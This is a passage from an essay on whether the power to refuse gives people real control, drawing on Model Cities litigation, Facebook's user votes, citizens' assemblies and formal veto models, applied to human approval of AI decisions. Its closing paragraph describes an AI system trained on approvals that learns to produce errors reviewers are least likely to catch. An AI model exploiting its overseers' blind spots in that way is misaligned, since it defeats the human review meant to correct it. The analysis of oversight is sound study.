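The next day Watson showed Hyde's letter to Meek and to Clarence Patton, the AWC's president. Patton was willing to help with a reply, but Meek was not. Watson had Baida ready to meet the AWC on Monday 9 June. She wanted a list of its board members to invite them, but the AWC had a policy of not giving her one. On 6 June Meek sent telegrams to Watson and the mayor asking them to postpone the reply until they had met the board, if possible on 9 June. Both sides wanted to meet that day, but the meeting never took place.

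Watson sent HUD her reply on the 9th instead. Under her revision, the AWC could nominate no more than a third of the corporations' directors. She said she had written it "without the participation, review or endorsement of the Area-Wide Council". HUD accepted the change on 3 July and added that the AWC could not choose any directors after the first year.

The AWC's veto did not prevent any of this. As Arnstein describes it, the veto applied to plans on their way to the city council, but Watson had sent her statement to Washington. The people who could change the AWC's role were negotiating outside the council process, where the veto did not apply.

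### When the AWC refused

The only thing the AWC could still withhold was its signature on a new contract. On 2 July Watson told its board and staff that any new agreement had to include the policies in her June statement. Patton and the AWC's financial secretary wanted to sign first and negotiate afterwards. The AWC refused, and talks ended on 10 July.

The dispute was also about money and management, as the trial judge emphasised in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* (Davis, 1971). By 1969 the AWC was receiving $51,000 a month. The city wanted to see staff résumés, set deadlines and review payments before releasing the money. City officials testified that the AWC kept poor financial records and had taken eighteen months over a job that should have taken two or three weeks. Meek answered that a partner whose every payment needs the administrator's approval is no longer a partner.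 Both complaints seem fair, since a public body has to account for its money, and whoever can delay an organisation's payroll has a good deal of influence over what it says.

Meek testified that he would rather have no Model Cities programme in Philadelphia than one in which citizens could not run projects. Davis took this as evidence that the AWC cared more about itself than about the neighbourhood, though Biggs found nothing in the record to support that view. The AWC refused to sign, but the programme went on without it. The city accepted a one-year federal grant of more than $3 million and set up another citizens' committee. The permanent version, installed in October 1970, had 47 members, at least 15 of whom had been associated with the AWC.

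The AWC's refusal was so weak because federal law required citizen participation but did not specify which citizens. In 1967 the mayor needed a partner to win the grant, and the AWC was the only serious candidate. Two years later the city had its plan and could recruit a replacement from among the AWC's own members.

### Three appeals

The AWC sued in August 1969. Davis dismissed the case that November, but the appeals court reversed him in July 1970. Judge Adams (1970) held in *North City Area-Wide Council, Inc. v. Romney* that HUD had broken the law by accepting fundamental changes to the programme that no citizens had helped to make, and by adding more changes of its own. Officials had to consult the AWC about specific major changes even though they already knew its views.

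But Adams also limited what the AWC had won. "The issue is not citizen veto or even approval," he wrote, but participation, negotiation and consultation in major decisions. The AWC's lawyers had asked only for the right to take part, not for a veto. That right was presumably easier to find in a statute that promised "widespread citizen participation" and never mentioned consent. The judgment therefore protected the AWC's right to be heard about its own demotion, but apparently nothing in the opinion would have stopped the officials from listening to it for a month and then making the same changes.

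The case went back to Judge Davis, who held a full nine-day hearing and ruled against the AWC again. He concluded that HUD had only applied a long-standing policy and that the AWC had caused the lack of consultation by refusing to cooperate. He wrote that HUD defined participation as access to decisions and a chance to influence them, with the local government making the final choice. He took this definition from the HUD bulletin of December 1968, which Arnstein, the best-known critic of token participation, had helped to produce.

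In 1972, Biggs reversed Davis's decision. He rejected the finding that the AWC had refused to meet, because there was no evidence that its telegram to Watson was insincere. He ordered the city to reinstate the AWC and to negotiate with it in good faith, along with HUD, over every change since May 1969. He hoped time might have "sweetened the minds of the parties".

In *North City Area-wide Council, Inc. v. George W. Romney* (1972), the third appeal, the Third Circuit said that the city and the Area-wide Council (AWC) had "bargained to the identical impasse" as in June 1969. The city would not remove the disputed terms. The AWC had lost its position three years earlier by refusing such a contract. This time it needed the $15,000 a month that the trial court had ordered for its staff, so it signed the city's contract, which would expire within months, while insisting that the terms were illegal.

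The AWC also lost the third appeal. The trial court had ordered it to hold elections for its board, which it had not done since before May 1969. The AWC argued that elections would keep it from helping to prepare the next year's programme, but the judges suspected that its officers were afraid of losing their seats. They upheld the order and added that their earlier rulings had never meant the AWC could force HUD to yield by holding out.

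This counts against the AWC. Its claim to negotiate for North Philadelphia depended on residents' support, and after three years without a vote nobody could tell how many still backed it. Its sixteen neighbourhood "hubs" had made it representative but slow. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia reports that factions formed early and that the hardliners' refusal to negotiate lost the AWC public support. The encyclopedia calls even the first court victory "pyrrhic", because the fight had ruined the AWC while the programme continued. In 1972 the AWC gave its own account, with Arnstein's help, in an article called "Maximum Feasible Manipulation", a play on the anti-poverty programme's "maximum feasible participation".

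The AWC's refusal could not block the disputed part of the plan, but its lawsuit delayed it. Davis records that HUD withheld approval from that part while the case was in court. Once the programme went ahead, Watson and her associates turned it into a source of political patronage, according to the Encyclopedia, and by 1972 charges of corruption and nepotism had led HUD to threaten to cut off all the money. HUD had wanted the citizens' group kept out of operations so that the group could scrutinise them independently, but its replacement apparently did not scrutinise them very well.

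### Bargaining without a strike

In *Citizen Participation in the Model Cities Program*, Kline and Le Gates (1971) hoped that the first appeal would lead to larger changes. They compared the Model Cities Act with the American labour laws of the 1930s. Both responded to unrest by giving a weaker party a recognised place in negotiations, and courts had gradually turned the labour laws into a real sharing of industrial power. Kline and Le Gates thought courts might likewise get city governments to share power with poor neighbourhoods. Kline had worked on the AWC's brief, so he was not a neutral observer.

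The comparison is a good one, but it also helps explain why the AWC failed. Under American labour law, an employer has to bargain in good faith but does not have to agree. Unions gain from bargaining largely because they can strike, which is costly for the employer. The AWC could only withdraw its participation, which left the city with a few months of recruiting to do. Good-faith bargaining between parties with such unequal alternatives tends to end the way the stronger party wants, as it did in 1972.

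HUD could also change the rules for every city at once. Some early programmes had used new corporations under neighbourhood control, similar to those planned for Philadelphia. Kline and Le Gates report that HUD then prohibited most of these corporations, except those for housing and community development. The rule they cite dates from November 1970, four months after HUD lost the first appeal. They thought residents still had some leverage over existing agencies that ran projects, because most funding was annual and a citizens' group could press for an agency to lose it.

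Even a group that keeps its authority may achieve little with it. Weissman (1978), in *The Limits of Citizen Participation*, studied a community-controlled jobs programme in San Francisco's Model Cities effort. He chose it because a militant neighbourhood organisation had built a substantial programme with federal money, which most such groups had not done. Earlier research had concentrated on how citizens took part and what they personally gained, and had found that independent neighbourhood groups had little influence on citywide anti-poverty programmes. Weissman asked what such a group could accomplish for poor people seeking work in the private economy, and what obstacles it faced. This is a harder test of participation than counting the seats residents hold, because even residents who fully control a training scheme do not control whom firms hire.

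### Advice that officials can choose from

Most citizen participation since the 1960s has not included a veto. Citizens make proposals, and a public authority decides what to do with them. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith, Galais and Alarcón (2018) traced 571 such proposals in Spanish municipalities and recorded whether the local government adopted, altered or dropped each one. They then used a multilevel model to separate the effect of a proposal's own features from the effect of the process and place it came from.

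The features of a proposal mattered more than the design of the process that produced it. Local governments were much more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support within the municipality. Proposals also did better when they came from higher-quality processes or from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget.

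This study was observational, so it can't rule out that cheap and uncontroversial proposals were simply better. Officials may have good reasons to turn down an expensive idea. Even so, the pattern makes the share of proposals adopted a poor measure of citizens' power. A town hall that accepts nine proposals out of ten may be accepting the nine it would have carried out anyway. A better test is how the authority responds when citizens ask for something costly that it did not already want.

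In France, President Emmanuel Macron convened the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals with help from experts and lawyers. Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or be enacted directly by regulation.

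He set aside three of them as soon as he received them: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The rest went to ministries and then to parliament, which passed a climate law in 2021 that weakened many of them. People still disagree about how many survived. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the proposals as adopted unaltered. Ministers counted far more by including partial versions and measures still in preparation. At a final session in early 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

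The counts differ mostly because the two sides define "adopted" differently. If the convention proposes to ban something and parliament bans a small part of it, one side counts a success and the other a refusal. The members had worked with lawyers so that their text could go forward as written, which makes the stricter count closer to what Macron had promised. But he had promised more than he could deliver, because he could send a bill to parliament unchanged but couldn't stop parliament from amending it. The members also wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution. Both houses had to agree on the wording first. They didn't, and the government dropped the plan in 2021.

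The convention had far more time and expert help than the residents of Providence who endorsed the playground plan, and its members wrote the proposals themselves. They had a large share of directive power during the drafting but lost it once they handed over the text. After that, they could not withdraw their proposals or reject a weakened version, and could only complain in public, as they did.

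### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012 Facebook offered every user a direct vote on its rules, which looked much closer to a veto than the board seats that the citizens of Philadelphia had fought over. In early 2009 the company had changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to let it keep users' material after they closed their accounts. Users protested, and the company withdrew the change. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, then announced that users would be able to comment and vote on future rules.

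Under the system that followed, Facebook published a proposed change and invited comments. If more than 7,000 users commented, it held a vote between alternatives. The result was binding if more than 30% of all active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Facebook's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 665,000 | About 74% for the new documents | Adopted them |
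| June 2012 | About 343,000 | About 87% for keeping the existing documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | About 88% against the changes, including the end of voting | Adopted them and abolished the vote |

None of the votes came near the turnout threshold. By December 2012 Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed around 300 million votes, roughly 450 times as many as people cast. Facebook followed its own rules throughout. When it proposed abolishing the voting system, users who took part rejected the proposal by a wide margin, but Facebook went ahead because turnout was too low to make the result binding.

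Facebook argued that the system no longer suited a company of its size and had come to reward the number of comments over their quality. This was partly right, since a campaign could easily collect 7,000 comments from a billion users. The low turnout probably meant that most users cared little about the terms of service, but it did not show that they agreed with the changes. The threshold treated everyone who didn't vote as if they had left the decision to the company, much as an automated system with a timer treats an operator's silence as consent.

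A different fallback would have made the same votes much more powerful. If a change had needed approval from 30% of users, Facebook could hardly have changed its terms. That rule would have been unworkable, but the votes' power depended heavily on which side had to gather the 300 million voters. Facebook also decided how prominently to announce the vote, and it wrote both documents on the ballot, so users had to accept or reject several changes as one package.

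### Ireland's assembly and referendum

Advice can also lead to a decision that citizens control. In 1983 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution gave a foetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. Politicians had avoided the question for years when, in 2016, parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge, Mary Laffoy, and put the amendment first on its agenda.

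Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women affected by the country's abortion law. In April 2017, 87% of those voting said the Eighth Amendment, which restricted abortion, should not stay as it was. 57% wanted to replace it with a provision letting parliament legislate on abortion. 64% favoured allowing abortion without requiring a specific reason, most of them with a time limit. These results went further than many politicians had expected.

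The recommendations of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion were not binding. A committee of members of both houses of parliament examined them for several months, then supported repealing the Eighth Amendment and allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks. The government drafted the constitutional change and published an outline of the law it meant to pass if voters agreed. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change on a turnout of about 64%, and parliament passed the law that December.

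The assembly alone would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, perhaps with some placation. Parliament chose the topic and could have ignored the assembly's advice, as the French government did with much of what its convention proposed. But the Irish constitution can change only by referendum, so acting on the advice required a vote of the whole electorate. A simple majority of those voting decided the result, with no minimum turnout.

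Later referendums showed that voters could refuse a proposal, which one approval could not prove. In March 2024, following another citizens' assembly, the government held referendums on the constitution's wording about the family and about care in the home. Ministers had changed the assembly's recommended wording, and some supporters of reform disliked the new version. About 68% of voters rejected the first amendment and 74% the second, so the old text stayed in force. The government couldn't treat the vote as advisory or put the question to a different electorate.

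The assembly deserves only part of the credit for the 2018 repeal. Public opinion on abortion had been moving for years, and campaigners had worked for repeal long before the assembly met. The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that they could safely hold a referendum than to change how people voted. That still gave it influence over the agenda, which voters in a referendum do not have.

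### Who controlled the terms

| Case | Who could change the rules | Who wrote the proposal | What happened after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | HUD and the city | The city and the AWC, then officials alone | The city replaced the AWC |
| French convention | The president and parliament | The members, then ministries and parliament | Members could not reject the altered version |
| Facebook | Facebook | Facebook | The company went ahead |
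| Irish referendums | Voters, on a proposal from parliament | The government and parliament, after an assembly's advice | The existing constitution stayed in force |

Neither the Irish voters nor Facebook's users wrote the question they voted on. The French members wrote their own proposals, as did the AWC for a while. Authorship alone therefore doesn't explain which groups kept their power. It affected how good a choice people had, but a group could write an excellent plan and still lose control of it.

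Control of the rules made more difference. HUD could redefine the AWC's role and Facebook could end the vote, but an Irish government could abolish referendums only by winning one. Control of the rules also determined whether a refusal held. The AWC's consent was necessary only as long as the city chose to renew the AWC's contract, and Facebook users' consent was necessary only if turnout reached a threshold they never came close to meeting. In both cases, the party seeking approval went ahead without it.

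## What the power to refuse can and cannot secure

The belief that a required signature keeps humans in control of AI decisions rests on a short argument:

1. Whoever can refuse a decision can prevent it.
2. Whoever can prevent a decision has power over it.
3. So the person who must approve an AI system's decisions has power over them.

The first premise of this argument is doubtful as a general rule, because Philadelphia's residents and Facebook's users refused and prevented nothing. But their cases don't show how much a refusal is worth when it does hold, as it presumably does for Nevada's referee. Economists and political scientists have studied that question with simple models, and their results mostly count against the second premise. The conclusion is also doubtful, because an approver who is free to refuse may still have no way of telling when she should.

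### Refusals that do not hold

American presidents have often announced that they would act alone if Congress failed to legislate. Foster (2020), in *Anticipating Unilateralism*, notes that in many of these cases Congress did not legislate and the president acted as promised. One of his examples is from 1942, when Franklin Roosevelt had the power to control most prices but not those of farm products. He thought he had to control those too to check inflation, and in September he told Congress that he would act alone unless it passed a law by 1 October. Congress passed one on 2 October. It was formally free to refuse, but by Roosevelt's account a refusal would have brought controls on food prices anyway.

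The president's veto can fail too, because Congress can enact a vetoed bill by a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that Congress tried to override about half of the regular vetoes between 1945 and 1992, and about 45% of those attempts succeeded. By those figures, a little over a fifth of these vetoes did not stop the bill.

The first premise therefore needs the condition that the decision can't take effect any other way. A Nevada ruling doesn't exist until a referee signs it, so the condition seems to hold there. It would fail if the department could pass a refused draft to another referee more likely to sign it.

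### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) examined what a binding refusal is worth when the approver can only say yes or no. They had in mind American towns where an official, such as a school superintendent, puts a budget to the voters. The official wants to spend as much as possible, often from a sincere belief in the service. If the voters reject the budget, they get a fallback set by law, which may be last year's spending or nothing at all. They can't hold out for a budget they would like better, because only the official can propose one.

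The same logic applies to a single approver. Suppose a benefits agency wants software to decide all of its routine claims, but a citizens' panel must approve the plan. The panel wants software to decide 50 percent of the claims, and it dislikes a share more the further it is from 50 percent in either direction. If the panel refuses, the share stays at some lower percentage, q.

The panel will accept anything that is at least as close to 50 as q is, which means anything from q up to 100 − q. The agency knows this and offers the top of that range. (Strictly, it offers the smaller of 100 and 100 − q. The cap of 100 matters only if refusal would be worse for the panel than anything on the scale.)

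| Fallback (q) | What the panel would accept | What the agency offers | How far the veto lowers the result from 100 | Result if the panel can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In every row, the panel ends up exactly as far from 50 as if it had refused, so the agency takes the whole gain from the agreement. In the last row, nobody can override the panel's veto, yet the result is the same as if it had none. This is a problem for the second premise, because the panel can prevent the decision in all three rows, but how much it can change the decision depends on what would happen if it refused.

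A right to amend gives 50 each time. The panel would replace the agency's number with its own, and the agency would accept this because it prefers 50 to any of the three fallbacks. Compared with the veto, the right to amend improves the result by only 10 points at a fallback of 40, but by 50 points at a fallback of 0. So directive power adds most for approvers who would be left worst off by refusing.

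Another example in the paper shows that the quality of the fallback matters more than its position on a scale. A highway department wants to replace an old bridge with the most expensive new one that voters will approve. If the new bridge is worth building, ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so large that every one of them would have preferred a smaller one.

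When an agency adopts AI, its fallback is the staff who used to do the work. Suppose the agency stops hiring once the software arrives, and its experienced people retire. Refusing to renew the contract then becomes more disruptive each year, and the panel will accept terms that it would have rejected at the start, although its formal rights haven't changed. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law sets the fallback and that the proposer can't influence it. An agency that controls its own hiring can influence it a good deal, which makes the panel weaker than the voters in their model.

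They also derive a "seemingly perverse and paradoxical result": voters can be better off if the official may impose some tax without asking them. In the panel's case, suppose the agency may let software decide 40% of claims on its own authority and needs consent only to go further. The fallback is then 40 and the result is 60. If reformers, wanting more control, require the panel's consent for any use of the software, the fallback drops to 0 and the agency gets 100, so the panel has less influence over the result even though it can refuse more.

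Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill before Congress in 1976 that would have required federal programmes to be justified from zero every five years. They warned that the reform might strengthen agencies whose programmes Congress could not bear to lose. The same caution applies to a sunset clause for an AI system, under which the system's authorisation lapses entirely unless somebody renews it. If the agency can no longer cope without the system, the approver would be in a better position with a clause that returns the system to an earlier, more limited version, even though a full lapse looks stricter.

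The model is highly simplified. It assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the approver will accept. Romer and Rosenthal suggest testing it in Oregon, where school districts could levy a certain amount without a vote. That amount was tied to each district's 1916 tax base and grew by 6% a year. If the model is right, districts with a tiny base in 1916 should spend more than similar districts with a large one. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing this test when they published, so their paper provides a theoretical argument but no evidence for it.

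More realistic assumptions would often help the approver. If the proposer has to make another offer after a refusal, the approver can reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. Cameron finds that presidents do this with Congress, though mainly over the most consequential bills. A veto usually kills lesser bills, because Congress has too little floor time for a second attempt. A rival proposer would help the approver even more. If two vendors who both want 100 have to compete for the panel's consent, each has a reason to undercut the other until they reach 50. Two drafts from the same system would not have this effect unless someone had set the system up to produce real alternatives.

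### Proposals that never arrive

So far the fallback has been below what the panel wants. Suppose instead that the software already decides 70% of claims and the panel wants to reduce that to 50%. The agency wants 100% but knows the panel will reject any increase, so it proposes nothing and the share stays at 70%. The panel can use its veto to block any expansion but not to reduce the existing share, because the agency will never propose a reduction.

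Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, gave this kind of situation its best-known name, "nondecision-making", which they defined as the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They argued that studies of American towns overlooked this practice when they identified the powerful by watching who won open disputes, since someone who keeps an issue from coming up doesn't have to win a vote on it. They had made the same point a year earlier in "Two Faces of Power".

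A log of a referee's approvals and refusals has the same gap as those town studies. It could show that she rejected, say, one draft in twelve and that the department corrected every rejected draft. It wouldn't show whether the department should have hired more referees instead of buying the tool, because nobody asked her that. New Haven's residents similarly voted on each part of a grant proposal but not on who should write it.

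A veto can also work against people who want to limit a practice. Cameron describes how presidents can have an agency act first and then use the veto to protect the result. In 2008, Congress passed a bill to stop the CIA from using waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, on terrorism suspects. President George W. Bush vetoed it, Congress failed to override him, and the practice remained available. The power to refuse favours whoever prefers the existing situation. An institution that deploys an AI system before asking for consent therefore gains an advantage, because its critics then have to get their own proposal approved.

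### Knowing enough to refuse

The panel in the first model knew what it wanted and understood what the agency offered, but many approvers lack that knowledge. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In their model, this does not require the people at the top to be weak or lazy.

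A boss and her subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be foolish. The boss has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because, although she knows it may not be the best project for her, it is a better bet than choosing blindly or doing nothing. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

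Write a for the probability that his favourite project is also hers. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, she gets her favourite project with probability

E + (1 − E)ea.

The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers cases where only he knows enough and their interests happen to coincide.

Suppose the subordinate is a capable AI system that finds the relevant facts 95% of the time (e = 0.95) and whose recommendation suits the approver in 80% of cases (a = 0.8). An approver who understands half of the cases succeeds 88% of the time. If her workload grows until she understands only one case in twenty, a tenth as many as before, her success rate falls by only 11 percentage points, to 77%. If a is 0.3 instead, the same loss of knowledge cuts her success rate from 64% to 32%.

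An institution that watches only the results will therefore notice an inattentive approver quickly when the system serves her badly, but hardly at all when it serves her well. The approver also has less reason to pay attention when the system serves her well. In Aghion and Tirole's equations, the benefit of being a little better informed is proportional to 1 − ea, which is about 0.24 when a is 0.8 and about 0.72 when a is 0.3. A sensible approver with limited time will therefore check a good system about a third as eagerly as a bad one. Any psychological tendency to trust machines would reduce her checking further.

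The paper lists other things that shift real authority to the subordinate. A boss with too many people to supervise can't look closely at any of them. Urgent decisions leave no time to investigate, and when several superiors share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to do it. Aghion and Tirole also remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to accept a document if they get involved only after it arrives. A reviewer who starts work only when the AI system's draft appears on her screen is in the same position, unless she has also heard the case.

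In the model, a subordinate whose boss often overrules him has less reason to investigate, so a boss who gives up some control may get better proposals. Many managers would recognise this, and it is a fair argument for interfering less with human staff. It applies much less to drafting software, which doesn't search the file less thoroughly because a referee rejected its last ruling. Firms that build and configure the software might still invest less in it if referees constantly rewrote its drafts, but the main drawback of close supervision in the model is probably smaller when the subordinate is a machine.

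A boss's power to overrule her subordinate can also discourage him from sharing information. Suppose he has background information that would help her investigate. If she becomes informed, she will choose her own favourite, which suits him only some of the time. If she stays uninformed, he gets his own favourite whenever he knows what it is, which happens with probability e. He therefore gains from informing her only if the chance that her choice suits him is greater than e. With e at 0.95, their interests would have to be almost identical. So the approver's formal authority gives a capable proposer with somewhat different interests a reason to withhold information from her. Aghion and Tirole find that when interests diverge, a subordinate who can't be overruled communicates more. The argument supports Arnstein's view that citizens need technical advisers who don't depend on city hall.

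The model overstates approvers' power in one respect. An informed boss can choose whichever project she likes, which is a form of directive power, while someone with a pure veto can only accept the proposal or do without. She gets a good outcome only if the proposer has found the right option and wants to propose it, which happens with probability ea. Knowing more can't raise her rate of good outcomes above ea.

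With e at 0.95, a at 0.3 and E at 0.5, she gets what she wants in about 28% of cases. In another 33% she recognises an unsuitable proposal and blocks it, in 33% she fails to recognise one and signs it, and in the remaining 5% the system has nothing to propose. If she had the right to choose for herself, she would get what she wants in 64% of cases.

The veto still has value. If unwelcome proposals do real harm, as wrongly denied benefit claims do, blocking half of them prevents half the harm. Aghion and Tirole also point out in a footnote that even an ignorant boss can use her authority if some projects would harm her and her subordinate can prove that his would not. She can refuse to sign until he proves it. Similarly, a referee could refuse any draft that doesn't cite the page of the record behind each finding, even before she has an opinion on who should win. This works only with evidence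 she can verify, so a fluent explanation that she can't check wouldn't help her.

The limit of ea also depends on a refusal ending the matter. If there are only two serious options and the proposer must respond to a refusal by proposing the other, refusing the first amounts to choosing the second. Nevada's department revises a draft when the referee disagrees with it, so she has more than a pure veto even when she doesn't rewrite the draft herself.

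### Being well served and having power

An approver who understands one case in twenty and succeeds 77% of the time may feel that the arrangement works, and in a sense it does. In a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, the philosopher Brian Barry proposed a way to describe what she lacks. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability, and success is the sum of the two.

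The approver's luck is ea, how often she would get what she wants if she signed everything unread. Her decisiveness is E(1 − ea), the chance that she is informed and that signing unread would not have got her what she wants. Their sum is the formula for success given above.

| Chance that interests coincide (a) | Chance that the approver is informed (E) | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
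| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.120 | 0.880 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.760 | 0.012 | 0.772 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.358 | 0.643 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.036 | 0.321 |

The approver in the second row gets better results than the one in the third, although the one in the third is about thirty times as decisive. Results therefore don't show how decisive an approver is. Accuracy figures for an AI system with a human approver report results (the last column), but people read them as evidence of the approver's decisiveness (the fourth column).

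Luck in Barry's sense need not be random. In his example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico gets its way more often, but this makes it luckier, not more powerful. He measures power by how much opposition someone can overcome. To judge an approver's power, one should therefore ask how often she would get her way if the system stopped serving her. Setting a to zero removes all the luck from the table. The diligent approver still succeeds half the time, and the overloaded one succeeds one time in twenty.

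The formal theory of voting has its own version of Barry's equation, which explains how an institution can sincerely call such an approver powerful. *Success versus decisiveness* (Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano, 2004) defines a voter as decisive if the result goes her way and would have been different had she voted differently. By that definition, a lone approver is decisive every time, the highest possible score, whether or not she has read what she signs. The measure is sound for comparing voting rules before anyone knows what the votes will be about, but it was not meant to show whether a voter can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

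An overloaded approver may have the right to refuse a decision without having power over it. Suppose a referee has ten minutes for each file and no access to the original testimony. Given what she knows, refusing would usually make things worse, so she has no good reason to exercise her right. To use it well, she would need more time and evidence, and her managers decide how much of either she gets. A referee who has an hour for each file but spends it on something else is in a different position. She could become informed whenever she liked, so she does have power over the decision and merely fails to use it.

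Laruelle and colleagues also show that a veto favors members who vote no. Suppose that a committee needs unanimity and that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. A member who votes no always gets that result, while a member who votes yes gets it only if everyone else agrees, which on a committee of five happens one time in sixteen. A veto is therefore useful to people who mainly fear what a system might do, but of little use to people who want something from it, such as unemployed claimants in Nevada. This measure of success also counts only whether a member wins the vote. By refusing, the panel would have won the vote but been left with the fallback it was trying to avoid.

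Lukes and Haglund object to this way of talking. They mainly criticize the political scientist Keith Dowding, who extended Barry's idea to "systematic luck". Dowding argues that capitalists often get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured, and that this shows luck more than power. Lukes and Haglund reply that chance is not a plausible explanation when results match a group's interests year after year. They argue that people's choices produced the structure, and that calling it "luck" treats those choices as if they were not political.

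For approvers, they are right about where to look, because the value of a depends on who chose the training data, who wrote the instructions and who settled on a 90% accuracy floor. For the approver, good service from the system is still luck in Barry's sense, since she didn't bring it about and couldn't restore it if it stopped. But her luck results from somebody else's power. A claimant who gets quick and accurate rulings has reason to be pleased, and also to ask who could change the settings.

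Their second objection is more awkward for the argument so far. Capitalists, they say, constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, because governments know that their electoral prospects depend on it. People can therefore have power over a result without doing anything to influence it. If that is true of investors, it may also be true of an approver who never refuses, and some of what is classed as luck in the table could be the effect of her having a veto.

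### A veto that nobody uses

The best reply a defender of human approval can make is that an unused veto may be working perfectly, because the proposer knows what the approver would reject and never proposes it. The political theorist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions and devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* to this kind of influence. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the rule with a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority is likely to accept. Congress passes them all, so an observer who counted only the votes would see a legislature that approves everything. Bachrach and Baratz say it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the president has power over Congress.

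The panel in the first model never refused anything either. The agency always made an offer just good enough for the panel to accept, but with a fallback of 40, the panel's power to veto still brought the result down from 100 to 60. So approval rates alone, however high, can't show that an approver is powerless.

American presidents provide the best-studied real case. Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the laws Congress passed. Among very important laws passed while the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. He explains that when Congress knows what the president will accept, it has little reason to send him anything else, so vetoes happen mostly when Congress misjudges him or gambles on overriding him. Much of the veto's influence comes from threats, which are very frequent under divided government and seem to win many concessions.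 The rise from 2% to 20% suggests that an approver with a working veto should refuse more often when the stakes are high and the two sides want different things.

A small extension of the earlier model shows when anticipating a refusal changes what the proposer proposes. Suppose the proposer values its own favourite option at 1, the approver's favourite at v, and a refusal at 0. If it proposes its own favourite, the approver notices and refuses with probability E, so the proposer's expected value is 1 − E. If it proposes the approver's favourite, it gets v for certain, so it will do this when v is greater than 1 − E.

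Let v be 0.6. If the approver understands half of the cases, the proposer can expect 0.5 from ignoring her, so it gives way. Whenever it is informed, it proposes what she wants, and she succeeds 95% of the time without refusing anything. This is far above the limit of ea, or 28.5%, which applied only because the proposer ignored her. If the approver understands one case in twenty, the proposer can expect 0.95 from ignoring her, so it does. The two approvers have the same veto and may well have similar records of refusal, but only the first influences the proposer.

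The reply therefore succeeds under certain conditions, which Bachrach and Baratz's analysis of threats helps identify. On their account, a threat gives power only if the other party knows what is expected of it, regards the sanction as a loss, would lose more by defying the threat than by complying, and believes the threat is serious. So an approver's threat to refuse gives her power only if the proposer can predict what she will refuse, expects her to notice it, and would lose more from a refusal than from a concession. She must also be able to accept the fallback, or nobody will believe she would choose it. If the proposer can simply resubmit the same thing next week, or take it to someone else, the threat loses most of its force.

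Even where these conditions hold, they may not last. Once the proposer has given way, nearly every proposal suits the approver. Checking gains her almost nothing (1 − e, or 0.05 in the example), so she has good reason to stop. When she stops, E falls and the proposer can safely go back to proposing what it prefers. An approver can escape this cycle only if something other than her own convenience keeps her checking, such as time set aside to check a random sample of files.

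The reply also holds only if the proposer cares about being refused. Members of Congress do, because a veto can waste months of their work. An AI tool that drafts a benefit ruling has no comparable stake, so the people who build, buy and configure it would have to anticipate refusals instead. In Nevada, the contract's accuracy requirement could give Google a reason to do so if the referees' corrections count towards the accuracy figure and Google stands to lose something by missing it. If neither is true, a referee could refuse drafts for years without giving anyone a reason to improve them.

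Developers can also train a system directly to anticipate approvers' reactions, using records of which of its drafts people approved. But such a system would adapt to everything that affects approval, including what the approvers overlook. If referees rarely check whether a document is missing but always notice clumsy wording, this training would produce well-written drafts with documents missing. Anticipated reaction gives an approver influence over the things she can observe, but it may leave her worse off on the rest, since the errors that remain will be the ones she is least likely to catch.

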